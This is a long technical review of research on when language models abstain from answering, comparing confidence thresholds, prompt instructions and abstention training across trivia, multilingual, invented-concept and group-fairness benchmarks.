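| 0.75 | outside threshold | 17% | 82% | +1.2 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | outside threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.5 |

Applying the threshold outside the model was clearly better at 0.5, mostly because the model then answered far more questions. When Moon made both methods answer the same number, neither was clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. At 0.75, the difference in points was within the margin of error. Both methods were far from ideal, since a system that answered exactly the questions it would get right would earn 23.7 extra points at 0.5 and 11.9 at 0.75.

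The outside threshold did much worse when the calibration questions came from a different dataset. Half of Moon's questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia, and half from PopQA, which asks about facts such as a person's occupation or place of birth. Moon drew equal numbers of PopQA questions from each tenth of the popularity range, so obscure subjects counted as much as famous ones.

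With calibration on TriviaQA and testing on PopQA, the outside threshold at t = 0.75 answered 29% of the questions and scored 6.6 points per 100 below always abstaining. These averages imply that only about half of its answers were right, although answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The "I abstain" line scored 0.5 points above always abstaining, so the two methods differed by 7.1 points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.1). At t = 0.5, the outside threshold scored 2.4 points below the "I abstain" line, but the interval included zero, and at t = 0.9 the two methods were almost equal.

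In the opposite direction, a threshold calibrated on PopQA was too strict for TriviaQA. At t = 0.75, the model answered 11% of the questions, and its score did not clearly differ from the line. At t = 0.5, its score was 10.4 points above the line.

Calibration doesn't change the order of the answers, so the failure came entirely from where the cut-off fell. Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% of the time on PopQA. A system calibrated on TriviaQA would assign all of them an 80% chance of being right, so it would show them at t = 0.75, even on PopQA.

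Moon notes that the two sets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. If popularity was responsible, a system with a threshold calibrated on common subjects would abstain too little on rare ones, and so give too many wrong answers in the domains its abstentions should flag.

The prompt line did best in this comparison mainly because it led the model to withhold nearly every answer, and its gain over always abstaining was tiny. The choice of prompt can also depend on the calibration data. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to pick the best of three options for each checkpoint: the rule alone, the rule with the line, or always abstaining. At t = 0.75, the rule with the line was picked for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and the chosen options beat the transferred threshold on PopQA. At t = 0.5, the rule alone was picked for 10 of them,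 and the chosen options did worse than the transferred threshold.

### Better answers or better abstentions

A model trained to abstain can have a lower selective risk for two reasons. It may answer more questions correctly, or it may be better at withholding wrong answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two by comparing the model's answers before and after training. At coverage c,

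selective risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A, answering ability, is the net number of errors that training turned into right answers, divided by the number of questions still answered. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and abstains on 30. Training has corrected a net five errors, and 24 of the 30 abstentions are on questions that the original model got wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 16%. In the formula, this is 0.571 − 0.071 − 0.343 = 0.157. An outside rule that abstained equally well but left the answers unchanged would have 40 − 24 = 16 errors, a risk of 23%.

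The paper applied this to TruthRL, which trains models to abstain using reinforcement learning, a method that makes replies with higher rewards more likely. By default, TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions (NQ), PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the team applied an outside threshold to the original model, set so that the original model answered as many questions as the TruthRL model.

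On average, 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, about the same as the 85% for semantic entropy given earlier. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain. Its advantage came from better answers, which lowered risk by about 5 percentage points. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, both methods answered 73% of the questions, but selective risk was 16% for TruthRL and 22% for the outside threshold.

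This suggested a simpler method, called TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The first stage trains the model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with no reward for abstaining. The second stage applies an external threshold to a confidence score. The table compares the average selective risk of TAPS and three abstention-training methods over the nine combinations. Each row uses the coverage that the abstention-trained method produced.

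| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (default reward) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The original model with an outside threshold already beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three settings of the abstention reward, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS had 5 points lower risk. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. This evidence suggests TAPS is a strong alternative to TruthRL, but not a consistently better one.

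Control over coverage is a clearer advantage. A developer using TAPS can move the threshold at any time, but changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining with a different reward for abstaining, and even that had little effect. With rewards of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, p, exceeds (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.5 to +0.5 should therefore raise the model's threshold from 25% to 75% and lower its coverage, but Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on PopQA rose slightly, from 19% to 23%. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by no more than 5 points across the three values of r.

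*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains one way that reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model the threshold. The method samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. Under the paper's point system, raising the threshold lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount. So if none of the sampled replies is an abstention, the comparisons stay the same and the model learns nothing about the new threshold.

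The paper also compared reinforcement learning with a separately trained selector, which estimates whether a proposed answer to a question is right. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, Qwen3-14B with the selector answered 31% of questions with a 14.5% error rate. The best of four reinforcement-learning variants answered 28% with a 22% error rate, though the training budgets differed. On NQ-Open, the selector ranked answers better than the original P(True) score (an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65), but the selector and all four variants still scored lower than always abstaining would have.

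### The remaining case for training

Training a model to abstain can still be useful. TruthRL improved the answers, and it decided when to abstain about as well as semantic entropy, which needs ten extra samples per question. Adding a probe to TruthRL can also help. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on NQ and PopQA, though it can't recover answers to questions on which the model has already abstained.

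Training a model for a single penalty may work better than training it to follow any threshold. Moon cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for one penalty beat a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high. Results also vary by model. At t = 0.75, Moon's training on two thresholds beat always abstaining in Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run, but not in OLMo 3.

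Applying the threshold outside the model requires access to a score and, if the developer wants to choose t as a probability, labelled answers for calibration. In one of Moon's tests on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the outside threshold did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labels and better when calibrated on 200. Adding a line to the prompt requires no labels, but the developer needs them to tell whether it helps.

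The team trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so the comparison between TruthRL and TAPS also doesn't show how either method handles subjects missing from its training questions, which is the case that matters most for sparse domains.

Both papers tested small and mid-sized open models (3 to 32 billion parameters in Moon's study, 7 to 8 billion in the TAPS study) on short factual questions only. Larger models may follow stated thresholds better. Moon found that in three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose.

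## Checking whether abstention rises in sparse domains

To find out whether abstentions flag sparse domains, a tester can group questions by corpus counts, or by another measure that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and then compare accuracy, confidence and abstention across the groups.

For the flag to be useful, confidence has to fall at least as fast as accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right in a common domain, with confidences spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0, and the threshold is 0.75. The system answers everything. In a sparse domain, accuracy drops to 40%. If the confidences there run from 0.3 to 0.5, the system abstains on every question. If they run from 0.7 to 0.9, it abstains on only a quarter, and at least 35 of every 75 answers it gives are wrong. (A small drop could be enough if scores hardly varied within a domain, but they usually vary a lot.)

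### Films, songs and basketball players

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared six models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The questions ask who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured how popular the entity in the question and the answer are by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that cover each one, and they also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both.

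Basketball is the sparsest of the three sets. Among the questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got wrong, the median player had pages in seven languages and appeared in one document with the correct birthplace. The median film had pages in 18 languages and appeared in five documents with its director. Songs are harder to rank, because the median song had pages in only seven languages but appeared in seven documents with its performer.

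The table shows accuracy and mean confidence, which is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% right, confidence 0.99 | 72%, 0.95 | 35%, 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72%, 0.90 | 36%, 0.79 | 13%, 0.60 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40%, 0.82 | 26%, 0.78 | 10%, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21%, 0.75 | 12%, 0.79 | 4%, 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47%, 0.88 | 25%, 0.87 | 7%, 0.82 |
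| Qwen2.5-32B | 44%, 0.88 | 19%, 0.84 | 8%, 0.80 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 40 percentage points from films to basketball, while confidence fell by only 11. Llama-3-8B came closest to passing the test, but its confidence fell only about half as far as its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more confident about birthplaces than about directors, although it got 96% of the birthplaces wrong. A threshold on this confidence score would probably make it abstain less in the sparser domain.

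Averaging over tokens may explain part of this, because it dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token. The questions also differ across the three sets, so sparsity may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

The wrong answers lean towards popular entities, most clearly in basketball. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true one. Its 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities (13%), whereas about 80% of its wrong answers for films and songs were distinct. Some repetition is unavoidable because there are fewer cities than directors, but the pattern suggests that the model names well-known cities when it lacks information about the player.

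Wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right one for films too, but the tendency is much weaker. Among the open models, between 48% and 64% of wrong directors were more popular than the right one, fairly close to an even split. ChatGPT's median wrong director was less popular than the right one.

Ni and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in wrong answers that are popular. They used partial correlations, which compare the rankings on two variables after removing whatever the other popularity measures can predict. For wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the model's answer, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. A model that names a film's producer as its director may be quite confident because the film and the producer are often mentioned together.

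In basketball, this correlation was close to zero, between −0.10 and 0.04 for the three models tested, because players and cities so rarely appear in the same document that how often they do varies little. Confidence was not consistently related to the answer's popularity either. For films, confidence in wrong answers rose with their popularity in all five open models but fell slightly in ChatGPT.

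Whether low confidence can flag rare subjects depends most on whether confidence rises with the popularity of the entity in the question. Confidence did rise with popularity for every model and dataset, but the partial correlation was never above 0.26. Holding the other measures fixed removes some of the effect of rarity, so the correlation may understate the connection. Still, low confidence seems to be a weak sign that the subject is obscure.

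### Correcting confidence with popularity

The team trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. This cut mean confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, but most of the reduction came from ordinary recalibration. The table compares the network with isotonic regression, which used confidence alone.

| Mean confidence in wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball | Average |
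|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.741 | 0.765 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.388 | 0.305 |
| Network with popularity measures | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.254 |

Isotonic regression accounts for about 90% of the average improvement but barely changes the order of the answers. The popularity measures do improve the order. In a separate comparison, adding only the count of shared documents raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The count helps because wrong answers about films or songs often share no document with the question's entity. Popularity helped least in basketball, where the data were sparsest, because true pairs of entity and answer are nearly as rare there as false ones.

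The correction also needs a lot of data. For each model and question set, the team trained the network on half of the answers, already marked right or wrong, and measured popularity with Wikidata and a full copy of Wikipedia. A builder without those resources can ask the model to estimate popularity itself. This raised the share of answers that the method correctly judged right or wrong from 77% to only 79%, compared with 84% for the measured values.

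### African languages

In a sparse language, unlike a sparse subject, a model may know a fact and still misread the question. Grimbly (2026) tested this in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* using AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions that professionals translated from English into 16 African languages. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters got about 69% right in English and 35% in the African languages; guessing would give 25%.

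Confidence seems to have fallen much less than accuracy from English to the African languages. On the questions used to compare calibration, accuracy was 71% in English and 36% in the African languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within bands of similar confidence, was 23 points in English and 43 points in the African languages. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than this gap, so it was at most 94% in English and 79% in the African languages. If the models were overconfident in every band, mean confidence equaled those limits, so it fell by 15 points while accuracy fell by 35.

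Confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the African languages, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. The languages themselves may be the cause, or the questions may only be harder there, since confidence often ranks hard questions badly in any language.

Grimbly changed the English questions used for comparison to separate the two explanations. One difficulty score was the error rate of up to 5,226 other open models on the English version of each question. The other came from the errors of the models in the study, excluding the one being scored.

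| English questions used | Gap in AUROC, difficulty from 5,226 models | Gap in AUROC, difficulty from the study's models |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.19 | −0.16 |

Matching accuracy makes the gap disappear, but only because confidence also ranks the hardest English questions poorly. Comparing questions of equal English difficulty keeps most of the gap. This comparison is also inconclusive, because the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty. Where accuracy was similar, it was close to chance in both English and the African languages, and confidence ranked the answers poorly in both. Grimbly concludes that the experiment can't distinguish weaker confidence from harder questions.

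The practical result doesn't depend on that distinction. If a model had to keep its error rate in an African language no higher than its English error rate, which averaged about 31%, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions (95% interval 5.1–10.4%). With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could answer 51%. Recalibrating each language separately cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage stayed low, at 7.5%, because recalibration didn't reorder the answers.

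At 7.6% coverage, a system would abstain on more than 92% of African-language questions. This apparently high flag recall doesn't show that the model detected a gap in its training data, because the abstentions come from a strict threshold that Grimbly chose for each language using the correct answers. Coverage also followed accuracy more closely than it followed a language's resources. Some languages in the better-resourced of the two African tiers had lower coverage than languages in the poorer tier, so ranking languages by abstention would not reliably show which had less data.

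Stated confidence was even less useful. Its average gap from accuracy was 0.56 in the African languages, compared with 0.43 for token probability, although the two were equally well calibrated in English. Machine translation into English raised accuracy by 9 points for the eight models below 32 billion parameters, and closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal English difficulty.

Using larger models didn't remove the problem. Between the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. All this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions translated from other languages, and a model may behave differently when someone writes to it in Hausa about a local matter.

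### French and Greek

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested whether models decline impossible mathematics problems equally well in English, French and Greek. They translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting essential information. One prompt only asked for a solution, and another also allowed the model to say the problem was unsolvable.

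A translated problem is as solvable as the original, so an ideal model would abstain on the same problems in every language. Any extra abstention on solvable problems in Greek would be due to the language, and so could flag Greek as sparse.

With the ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models instead rejected more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, and fewer of the solvable ones. They were better at abstaining in Greek even though they solved fewer problems there. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 52% of the solvable problems in English and 44% in Greek. A monitor that tracked increases in mistaken abstentions would have flagged English rather than Greek.

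The result changed when the prompt mentioned unsolvable problems. The Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 31B then rejected unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages, but rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. Abstention has to rise in this way to flag sparse training data, but a rise that depends on one extra instruction is hard to rely on.

Models with extra training in one language are stronger evidence against treating abstention as a sign of missing data. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no Greek in its pretraining data, and with the second prompt it abstained more successfully in English than in French or Greek. Llama-Krikri-8B, a version of the same model adapted to Greek, abstained more in Greek than in English on both solvable and unsolvable problems. French-Alpaca-8B showed the same pattern in French. If abstention signaled missing data, training on a language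 should have made the model less likely to reject solvable problems in it.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether a problem was solvable. For four of the six models, the probe was clearly less accurate in Greek than in English. But the outputs of the Qwen3 models and Gemma agreed with the probe slightly more often in Greek (73% versus 69% in English for Qwen3-4B). These models may therefore represent solvability less clearly in Greek, while their outputs match that representation slightly more often. The differences are small, and chatbots are also used in languages with far less training data than Greek.

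### Concepts that do not exist

The most extreme sparse domain is one with no training data. To create concepts like this, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real ones. For instance, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They kept a concept only if a search of Dolma, an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, found no exact match under four capitalization patterns. They then asked 23 models about the resulting 62,411 concepts.

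Any description of an invented concept is false, so the model should always abstain. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate here as the share of questions on which the model does not abstain. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives flag recall for a domain with no data. The table shows hallucination rates for a subset of about 1,000 invented technical terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" | "Where?" |
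|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, nearly always labelled fake terms as fake when asked whether they existed, but when asked what such terms meant, it described 42% of them. The wording of the question matters because users rarely ask whether something exists before asking about it.

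Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably reduced hallucination. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was built from. But SaulLM 7B, trained on legal text, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. Training on more text from a domain can apparently make a model more likely to explain invented terms that sound like they belong to that domain.

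High abstention on invented concepts is only informative if the model still answers questions about real ones. Jung and Gonen compared the invented concepts with common ones that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the eight models compared abstained much more often on the invented concepts. However, the models that did so most reliably, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so some of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain.

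The comparison with rare real concepts is closer to the question of sparse domains. Jung and Gonen selected concepts that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma, and calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts, and at 0.31 with those on common concepts. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or assuming a spelling mistake. On common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said the requested detail was unavailable.

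This is the best evidence so far that abstention responds to rarity rather than only to difficulty. But the correlation shows only that the two rates rise and fall together. If three models abstained on 80%, 60% and 40% of invented concepts and on 40%, 30% and 20% of rare ones, the correlation would be perfect even though flag recall was half as high for the rare ones. A manual check of 64 abstentions also found that 17% included false information about something related.

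Dolma is also not the training data for most of these models, though one of them, OLMo-7B, was trained on it. Some systems now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen observed that this often helps them reject invented concepts, because the search finds nothing. It may help less with a rare concept, for which the search returns a few poor matches.

### Reasoning training

Jung and Gonen found high hallucination rates in models trained to reason before answering, but they didn't compare those models with otherwise identical ones that lacked the training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AbstentionBench*. They measured how often 20 models, mostly from 2024, abstained on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets.

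Two models with reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained on 24% fewer of these questions on average than the models they were built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning text often included expressions of doubt, but the model then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning raised s1.1's accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse. Model size had almost no effect on abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention.

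Most of these questions are unanswerable for reasons unrelated to sparse data. A question may have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or leave out something essential. For example, an owner may ask how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight, which more pretraining text about dogs wouldn't supply. Only one of the six categories, questions about events after pretraining, clearly depends on missing data.

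The results therefore show that reasoning training can weaken a model's general readiness to abstain, which would lower flag recall in every domain, but not how it affects the difference in abstention between common and sparse domains. Some of the drop in abstention on rare facts could be justified, because reasoning helps recent models recall facts they have stored but can't produce directly. Longer reasoning isn't always harmful, since GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less on PhantomBench with medium reasoning than with low, although it more often ran out of space before finishing.

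### What leading models do when they lack an answer

For the newest models, the main public evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models can't use tools, and they are told in the prompt that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

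With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions that the model did not get fully right. It differs from PhantomBench's measure, which covers every question, and from selective risk, which covers only questions the model answered.

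When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Leading models have since improved. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

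In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and that its hallucination rate was roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%.

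A model with 1.7 billion parameters can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably got its low rate by declining most questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

Even together, the two figures don't show whether a model's abstentions flag sparse domains. Suppose a model fails to give the right answer to 1,000 questions, 40 of them about a sparse subject. If it answers all 40 wrongly and abstains on the other 960, its hallucination rate is 4%. That rate would match the best models on the benchmark, even though the model never abstained on the sparse subject.

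A breakdown by domain could show whether abstention rises where training data is sparse, but the one Artificial Analysis publishes compares models within each domain. It colours each domain from the worst model's net score to the best. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. This helps someone choose a model for legal questions, but it doesn't show whether a given model abstains more on law than on business. The net score also mixes abstention with accuracy.

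Jackson and colleagues chose the benchmark's domains for their economic importance, not their sparsity. They took the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were difficult for leading models. A question about the exact version number of a popular programming tool can be very hard even though the web covers the tool thoroughly. Using the benchmark to test sparsity would require counting the relevant documents for each question and comparing abstention rates between questions with many and few such documents. Even then, the test would miss languages with little training data, because all the questions are in English.

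## Using one threshold for common and rare domains, or several

An overall error target doesn't limit errors in a rare domain, and abstentions may not reveal that errors there are frequent. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions, 500 of them from a rare domain, and applies the same threshold to all of them.

| Domain | Questions | Answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
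| Common | 9,500 | 8,550 (90%) | 342 | 4% | 950 |
| Rare | 500 | 300 (60%) | 90 | 30% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,850 (88.5%) | 432 | 4.9% | 1,150 |

The overall risk meets the 5% target, although 30% of the answers in the rare domain are wrong. The system abstains four times as often in the rare domain as elsewhere, and its abstentions flag 40% of rare-domain inputs. But only 200 of the 1,150 abstentions, or about 17%, are in that domain.

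These totals depend on the mix of questions, even if the system behaves in exactly the same way within each domain.

| Rare domain's share of questions | Flag recall | Flag precision | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 4% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 17% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 14.4% |

Overall risk exceeds 5% only when rare questions make up more than about 5.7% of the total. So the rarer the domain, the harder it is to notice its errors from the overall risk or to find the domain among the abstentions.

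### When a stricter threshold makes a group worse off

A builder who notices the 30% might raise the threshold for every domain. This usually lowers overall risk, but it can raise the error rate in the group that already has the most errors, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading cue that usually agrees with the right label.

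| Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs (CelebA) | gender |
| Waterbird or landbird (Waterbirds) | water or land in the background |
| Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays (CheXpert-device) | a support device, such as a chest tube |
| Toxicity of online comments (CivilComments) | a mention of Christianity |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | negation words |

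A classifier that relies on a cue such as the background does badly on groups where that cue is misleading, such as waterbirds photographed over land. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The worst group's accuracy fell steadily on CelebA and moved in both directions on three other datasets. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

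An answer's margin is its confidence if the answer is right, or minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the system abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the builder raises the threshold from 0 to 1.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
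|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Rare, mostly right | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Rare, mostly wrong | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Raising the threshold removes the middle of each curve and leaves the two tails. If the centre of the curve is below zero, the tail of wrong answers is larger, and its share of the remaining answers grows. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts at 50% or more and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%. Overall accuracy can rise even as the mostly wrong group gets worse. If that group makes up 5% of the questions, overall accuracy still rises from 82% to 94%.

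A group can also gain much less than the overall figures suggest. The team compared each classifier with an imaginary rule that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random from all groups. If the mostly right group in the table made up 5% of the questions, this rule would give it an accuracy of 85% rather than 68%. The real classifiers were also much less accurate than this rule in their worst groups.

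If two groups had the same margin distribution, every threshold would give them the same coverage and the same risk. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this, but training for equal accuracy made the margin distributions much more alike. The training method was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises a model's loss on whichever group it does worst on. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

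Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found the same harm in CLIP and SigLIP, newer models not trained on the bird pictures. These models classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible labels. The score was the gap between how well the two best-matching labels fit the picture. The table shows what happened with the descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird" when the threshold rose enough to cut coverage from about 90% to about 70%.

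| Model | Overall risk | Risk in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 27.9% → 24.6% | 57.2% → 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | 37.2% → 34.7% | 73.0% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP | 14.6% → 10.3% | 51.2% → 52.7% |

With descriptions of 200 bird species instead, the worst group's risk never exceeded 31%, and it fell in all three models. Both results fit the 50% rule.

The team also tried using only the strength of the best match as the score. At 80% coverage with the species descriptions, this cut the gap between overall coverage and the least-covered group's coverage from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, but raised overall risk by about 2 points. On NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Mixing random noise into a score also evens out coverage. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, some mixture of the old score and noise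 did better than the new score.

### The same confidence in different domains

A single threshold also fails when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different domains. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They tested it on an even mix of SQuAD and another dataset, such as news or trivia. Its accuracy was about 80% on SQuAD and 40–50% on most of the others. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere.

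To fix this, they trained a second model that used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while getting 80% of its answers right.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
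|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

Adding a second model accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement, and training it on unfamiliar questions accounted for the rest. The second model had almost no advantage when every test question came from one source. Within each domain, BERT's probability apparently ranked answers about as well as the second model did, and the problem came from applying one threshold to a mixture of domains.

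This experiment was designed so that everything outside SQuAD was unfamiliar to the question-answering system. Current language models have seen some text from most domains, and newer methods train confidence scores to carry over between domains. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a score on mathematics problems in some languages and tests it on others, for instance fitting on Romance languages and testing on non-Romance ones. The average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trains on mathematics and improves calibration on science and trivia questions, though rival methods sometimes rank errors slightly better.

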